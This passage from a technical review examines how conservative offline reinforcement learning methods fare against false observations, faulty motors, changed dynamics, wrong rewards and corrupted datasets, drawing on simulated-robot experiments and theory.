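RO2O (Robust Offline-to-Online), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends RORL's methods to online training. It keeps an ensemble of critics, an uncertainty penalty and smoothing against adversarial samples, and it uses the same objective before and after deployment. "Robust" here means robust to the drop in performance that often follows when an offline policy starts to learn from new experience, not to distorted observations.

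The uncertainty penalty is well suited to this use because it shrinks automatically once new experience brings the critics into agreement. However, the penalty also discourages the policy from trying the unfamiliar actions that would provide this experience.

Online experience can also correct the overestimates that smoothing causes. It may not make RO2O more robust to faulty sensors, because if the sensors work throughout the online phase, the policy encounters no false readings during it.

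### Attack knowledge, cost and comparability

The defences differ in how much the attackers in their tests knew, and in when they need extra computing power.

| Defence | Best-informed attacker on observations | Extra work in training | Extra work per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4RL | Knows the policy and its critics | Evaluates two copies of each state | None |
| Neighbour mixing | Knows the network under attack | Searches for neighbours, slightly slower steps | None |
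| Actor defence | Knows the policy and trains a fresh critic | 4.55 hours instead of 3.05 | None |
| Critic defence | Knows the policy and trains a fresh critic | 5.56 hours instead of 3.05 | None |
| DMBP | Knows the policy and its critic | Trains a separate diffusion model | Several denoising steps |
| SCAS | Not part of its main tests | Trains a model of the environment | None |
| RO2O | Not part of its main tests | Trains an ensemble on perturbed states | None |

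Neighbour mixing adds little computation. For Walker2d, the neighbour search added about six seconds of preparation and two gigabytes of graphics memory, and a million training steps took 7.4 hours. DMBP adds computation while the controller is running, when time is more limited. A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per action, and all the denoising steps must finish within that time.

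Scores from different studies can't be used to rank the defences. Nguyen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both trained TD3+BC on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data and added Gaussian noise with a nominal standard deviation of 0.05. Their scores without noise were close, at 91.9 and 90.8, but with noise they were 60.1 and 42.2. This 18-point gap is more than seven times the 2.4 points that neighbour mixing added. Different scaling of the observations could explain the gap.

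A defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. With S4RL, neighbour mixing and the two penalties, all the protection is in the trained network, so an attacker needs only a copy of it to search for weaknesses. With DMBP, the policy acts on the denoiser's reconstruction. An attacker who knows only the policy will look for readings that would fool it directly, and the denoiser may remove them. An attacker who also has the denoiser can look for readings that it reconstructs wrongly, or shift the estimate a little further from the true state at each step. No published test of DMBP seems to include such an attacker.

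None of the main experiments on these defences use a physical robot either. Even the robot arms in the S4RL experiments are simulated, and the sensor faults are noise, shifts or missing values that the experimenters added.

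## Robustness to faulty actuators, changed dynamics, wrong rewards and corrupted data

False observations are only one problem an offline policy can face. A motor may deliver less torque than the policy requests, the floor may be more slippery than it was when the data was recorded, or the dataset may contain wrong rewards or falsified transitions. Researchers use "robust" for protection against any of these problems, so the claim that conservatism impairs robustness can hold for one disturbance but not another.

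| Disturbance | When it occurs | What goes wrong | What stays correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False observation | During deployment | The reading that reaches the policy | The robot's state and the effect of each torque |
| Faulty actuator | During deployment | The torque that the motor delivers | The reading and the requested torque |
| Changed dynamics | Between recording and deployment | The next state that follows a torque | The reading |
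| Wrong rewards | Before training | The recorded rewards | The recorded states and actions |
| Corrupted data | Before training | Any part of some transitions | The other transitions, and the robot itself |

### Faulty actuators

Ayabe and colleagues trained BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on data from Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They then simulated faulty motors by multiplying the requested torque at each joint by a factor that stayed fixed during each episode. The factor ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and from 0.5 to 1.5 on Ant.

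For random faults, they drew the factors uniformly from these ranges. For worst-case faults, they used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate faults, combines them, and retains those that reduce the policy's reward most. The search ran for 30 generations and needed no access to the policy's network.

They ran the same tests on PPO, SAC and TD3, which were trained online. The table gives the unnormalised reward per episode, averaged over the three algorithms in each group.

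| Robot and training | Working motors | Random faults | Worst-case faults | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 | 85% |
| Hopper, offline, medium data | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 | 63% |
| Hopper, online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah, offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 | 94% |
| HalfCheetah, offline, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 | 41% |
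| HalfCheetah, online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 | 42% |
| Ant, offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 | 129% |
| Ant, offline, medium data | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 | 57% |
| Ant, online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 | 75% |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable than online ones, mainly because of the offline setting. The expert-data results for HalfCheetah and Ant support these conclusions, but on Hopper the offline and online policies lost about the same share of their reward.

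The medium-data rows weaken the conclusion further. The same three conservative algorithms produced these policies, yet they didn't lose a larger share than the online policies on any robot. Ayabe and colleagues attribute their greater robustness to the wider variety of states and actions in the medium data. The slower gait on HalfCheetah may also have helped. The study didn't test any offline method without conservatism, so it can't show how much conservatism contributed.

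Conservatism could nevertheless do harm. If a motor delivers 70% of the requested torque, the policy must request about 0.86 to obtain 0.6, but if the data contain only requests near 0.6, a policy constraint pulls the policy back towards 0.6. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* states a lemma that a method enforcing such a constraint can't generally learn to compensate from clean data when compensation requires actions too far from the behaviour policy.

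But the argument for the lemma also relies on the data containing no faulty motors. Without the constraint, the policy could request 0.86, but it couldn't learn to do so from the data. The lack of relevant experience is therefore a more basic obstacle than conservatism.

### Learning to compensate for a fault

To make policies robust to actuator faults, Ayabe and colleagues added faults to the dataset by multiplying the recorded expert actions by random or worst-case fault factors, then trained on the result. Random factors changed performance little overall. Worst-case factors reduced the average reward even when the motors worked, from 2,533 to 454 on Hopper and from 10,814 to 857 on HalfCheetah.

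The reason is that they changed the actions in the dataset but kept the original rewards and next states. Suppose the expert applied a torque of 0.5 and the fault factor is 1.3. The altered dataset pairs a torque of 0.65 with the outcome that 0.5 produced, so the policy learns to output 0.65. With the same fault during deployment, the motor delivers 0.845. To compensate, the policy should have learned to output about 0.385.

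These policies even did somewhat better with random faults than with working motors, perhaps because a random fault sometimes cancelled the error they had learned. The experiment shows that mislabelled actions are harmful, but it is weak evidence about recordings from a robot with real faults, which would pair each requested torque with the outcome the faulty motor produced.

In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto obtained this kind of experience through online training. They first trained TD3+BC on expert data, then removed its behaviour-cloning term and continued training for a million steps in the simulator. Worst-case faults affected half of the training episodes on Hopper and a tenth on the other robots. They searched for new faults for the final tests. The table gives normalised scores.

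| Robot and test | Offline only | Online from scratch, with faults | Fine-tuned without faults | Fine-tuned with worst-case faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, working motors | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, worst-case faults | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah, working motors | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah, worst-case faults | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 55.3 |
| Ant, working motors | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 130.0 |
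| Ant, worst-case faults | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 91.6 |

Training with faults improved performance under faults on every robot. It also lowered Hopper's score and raised Ant's when their motors worked. The agents trained from scratch still walked poorly on HalfCheetah and Ant with working motors, so their low scores under faults partly reflect unfinished training.

Fine-tuning without faults also made HalfCheetah and Ant much more robust, but hardly changed Hopper's score under faults. The gains could be due to the new experience or to the removal of the cloning term. When a separate experiment kept the cloning term during fine-tuning with faults, learning was slower and the final scores were slightly lower. Conservatism therefore impaired robustness here, but only mildly, which is a weaker effect than the incompatibility the paper claims.

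A further refinement raises the probability of faults when the policy's smoothed score improves and lowers it when the score falls. After three million steps, this adaptive schedule gave Hopper a score of 97.5 with working motors and 81.5 under worst-case faults. A schedule that raised the probability steadily gave 76.5 and 79.1, so the adaptive one avoided most of the loss in performance with working motors. Neither schedule covers delayed commands or motors already at maximum torque, where requesting more torque can't help.

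### Planning for the worst dynamics

A faulty motor is a special case of changed dynamics, because the same request now leads to a different next state. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning prepares for such changes by considering a whole set of possible environments. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, define this uncertainty set as all transition probabilities within a chosen distance σ of a nominal model. The robust value of a policy is its expected return under the worst member of the set. With discounting, the corresponding backup for the best policy is

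Q(s, a) = r + γ min over P in U(s, a) of E_P[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where U(s, a) contains the permitted probabilities for the next state.

Suppose a torque keeps the robot upright with probability 0.9 and makes it fall with probability 0.1, and that being upright is worth 80 and falling is worth 0. The expected value of the next state is 72. If the uncertainty set allows the probability of falling to rise by 0.1, the worst case is 0.8 × 80 = 64. A safer torque with a worst case of 68 would then be the better choice.

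The same calculation can serve as value pessimism. An offline program doesn't know the true transition probabilities, so it can consider all models consistent with the data and plan for the worst one. If the set contains the true model, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value. RAMBO (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) applies this idea to neural networks. It trains a world model to lower the policy's value while predicting the recorded transitions well. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) lists RAMBO among the methods that achieve pessimism through adversarial training.

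Pessimism and robustness still need sets of different sizes. Uncertainty about the recorded environment shrinks as data accumulate. In the example, the estimated probability of falling might be off by up to 0.2 after ten recorded attempts and by only 0.02 after a thousand, which would raise the worst-case value from 56 to 70.4. But if the floor may become slippery enough to add 0.1 to that probability, the program should plan for a worst-case value of 64 even after a million attempts on the dry floor.

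Conservatism like RAMBO's can therefore help with changed dynamics where the data are sparse, but it gives little protection where they are plentiful, because the model must match them closely. An uncertainty set with a fixed radius protects familiar states too, but it may make the policy needlessly cautious if the floor never changes.

Ghosh and colleagues also assume that the worst model can't produce next states that were impossible in the nominal one, so their robot can prepare for more frequent falls but not for a new kind of accident. They study learning by trial and error, where an accident that is possible in the nominal environment may still be too rare there for the agent to learn from it.

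Worst-case planning gives no comparable guarantee against false observations, because the definition assumes that the policy always receives the true state. If a robot is left of a post but its sensor places it on the right, the policy steers the robot into the post.

In a nearly deterministic simulator, Ghosh and colleagues' assumption rules out treating the wrong steering as a change in the dynamics. Such a change would mean that, from the true state on the left, the command "left" moved the robot right. That next state was impossible under the correct command, so the assumption excludes it from the set. Allowing such outcomes for every command would make the set so large that hardly any plan would look safe.

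### Wrong rewards

Pessimism can be a clear advantage when the rewards are wrong. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on D4RL data with the rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. None of these labels specifies that Hopper should move forward or stay upright. Yet two provably pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally learned good policies from them on Hopper's random and medium data and on Walker2d's medium data. A few of these policies scored higher than those trained with the true rewards.

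The explanation is pessimism combined with a bias in the data. Recordings of Hopper stop when it falls, so the long ones contain mostly successful hopping. Suppose all recorded rewards are zero and a pessimistic agent assigns a value of −100 to anything outside the data. With γ = 0.99, a path that leaves the data after ten steps is worth about −90, while a path that stays inside is worth 0. The agent therefore learns to remain where recordings continue, which for Hopper means staying upright. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct".

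When they used wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final transition before each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data. An ordinary Bellman backup assumes no further reward after an episode ends, so with zero rewards a fall would be worth the same as hopping forever. With that transition missing, the fall is an unknown outcome, so pessimism discourages it.

Their theorem states three main conditions:

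- The data must cover the states and actions of an optimal policy.
- The algorithm must be sufficiently pessimistic.
- The data must have a positive bias. This means that any policy that does well on the wrong rewards while staying within the data also comes close to the best true return.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Data from an optimal policy satisfy it for any reward, because an agent can stay within the data only by acting optimally. Data from a poor policy can also satisfy it if the data collector ends bad attempts early. If the data contain many ways to survive and only some earn a high true return, the agent needs correct rewards to choose between them.

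The failures fit this account. HalfCheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so their length doesn't indicate how well it ran. When trained with wrong rewards on HalfCheetah, the algorithms mostly matched the behaviour policy or behaviour cloning at best. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which come from many different policies, agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with true ones.

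The kind of pessimism also matters. With wrong rewards on Walker2d's medium data, CQL failed almost completely, while IQL, which has no explicit pessimism, was more reliable. A conservative method may therefore avoid overestimates but still plan too poorly to stay within the data for a whole episode.

Li and colleagues conclude that if the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will rarely leave them. They tested this by deleting all transitions with a safety cost from a benchmark of constrained tasks, then training ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised safe methods, except on tasks that involve moving in a circle, where safety costs were higher.

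Like state correction, this protection assumes correct observations.

The survival effect also makes the benchmark scores that much of this field relies on harder to interpret. A method may do well on Hopper because it stays within good data, not because it maximises reward. Li and colleagues suggest training each method with wrong rewards as a control. They estimate a dataset's bias by dividing the best possible return by the difference between that return and the worst return obtained with the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst agent earns 80, the estimate is 5. If the worst agent earns only 20, the estimate is 1.25, and the true rewards matter much more.

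The same effect can do harm when the data are biased away from the desired behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that correct rewards may then fail to produce that behaviour, and that relabelling the rewards won't easily remove a social bias from the data.

### Corrupted training data

Wrong rewards leave the recorded states and actions intact, but logging errors or an attacker can change any part of a transition. Conservatism doesn't directly protect against this corruption because it favors actions that appear in the dataset, whether or not the data are correct. If an attacker inserts transitions in which locking both knees receives a large reward, that action becomes familiar, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions doesn't apply to it.

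Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of corrupted training data in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. According to Ayabe and colleagues' summary, IQL withstood the corruption better than the other offline methods.

A likely reason is that IQL's policy only imitates recorded actions. A corrupted value can change the weight of a recorded action, but it can't lead the policy to an unrecorded one, as it could with an actor that searches for the highest Q-value. This conservatism probably helps, but the policy will still imitate corrupted actions if their weights are high enough.

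Robust IQL makes three changes to IQL. The first is to normalise the observations, so that all readings are on a common scale. The second is to replace the squared error in the critic's training with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. Under the squared loss, an error of 100 pulls on the estimate a hundred times as hard as an error of 1. Under a Huber loss with a threshold of 1, both pull equally hard, so a few extreme targets have much less influence.

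The third change is to use a quantile of several critics' estimates, such as the lower quartile, which a quarter of them fall below. Suppose five critics estimate 10, 60, 62, 64 and 66, and corrupted data caused the 10. Taking the minimum would give 10, the estimate that corruption lowered most. The lower quartile is 60, which is still cautious but doesn't depend on how low the corrupted estimate is.

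*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) extends research on corrupted data to policies that continue to learn online after offline training.

### Pessimism with many irrelevant features

Theory also shows that the form of pessimism matters. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can arbitrarily change a fraction ε of its trajectories. Each state-action pair has d features, but only s of them affect the rewards and transitions, and it is not known which. Earlier guarantees are useless in this setting because there are fewer trajectories than features.

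Pessimistic value iteration, the method in Jin and colleagues' theorem, needs a penalty large enough for every state-action pair. If the relevant features are unknown, the penalty must account for the worst small set of features at each pair, which can differ between pairs.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, each active in a different thousandth of the pairs, and the data cover all of them evenly. Leaving out a constant factor, the squared uncertainty of an active feature is 1,000. For a fixed set of ten features, the average over all pairs is 10, because the set contains the active feature only 1% of the time. If the program can choose a new set for each pair, it always includes the active feature, and the average is 1,000. The penalty is then so large that the guarantee is nearly vacuous, even without corruption. Tran and colleagues don't show that the algorithm must perform badly.

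Their alternative is an actor-critic method that fixes the policy first. Among all critics that fit the data well enough, it chooses the one that assigns the policy the lowest value at the starting state. This makes the policy's overall value pessimistic without requiring a penalty at every pair. With enough data, the loss then grows no faster than

H³ √(κ s ε)

up to constants and logarithms, where H is the number of steps and κ measures how poorly the clean data cover the optimal policy's path.

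This bound requires an estimator that is too slow for large problems. A faster one replaces √ε with the fourth root of ε. If the attacker changes one trajectory in 10,000, that factor rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Even with the faster estimator, choosing the critic remains computationally hard. The first bound is also loose. For ten steps and κ = s = 1, it equals 10 before constants, which is the largest possible return. The result is more useful for comparing two forms of pessimism than for predicting how a robot would perform.

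### Conflicting demands on the data

More varied training data can improve one kind of robustness and reduce another. In Ayabe and colleagues' tests, policies trained on more varied data were more robust to faulty motors. Li and colleagues found that such data can also make an agent more sensitive to wrong rewards, because it adds ways to survive without doing the task.

Recordings of stumbles and recoveries should stay in the dataset if the reward labels are reliable but the motors may not be. If only the rewards are doubtful, it may be better to delete them. If both are doubtful, deleting the recordings could remove the corrective actions that a weak motor requires, while keeping them gives a pessimistic agent more freedom to follow the wrong reward.
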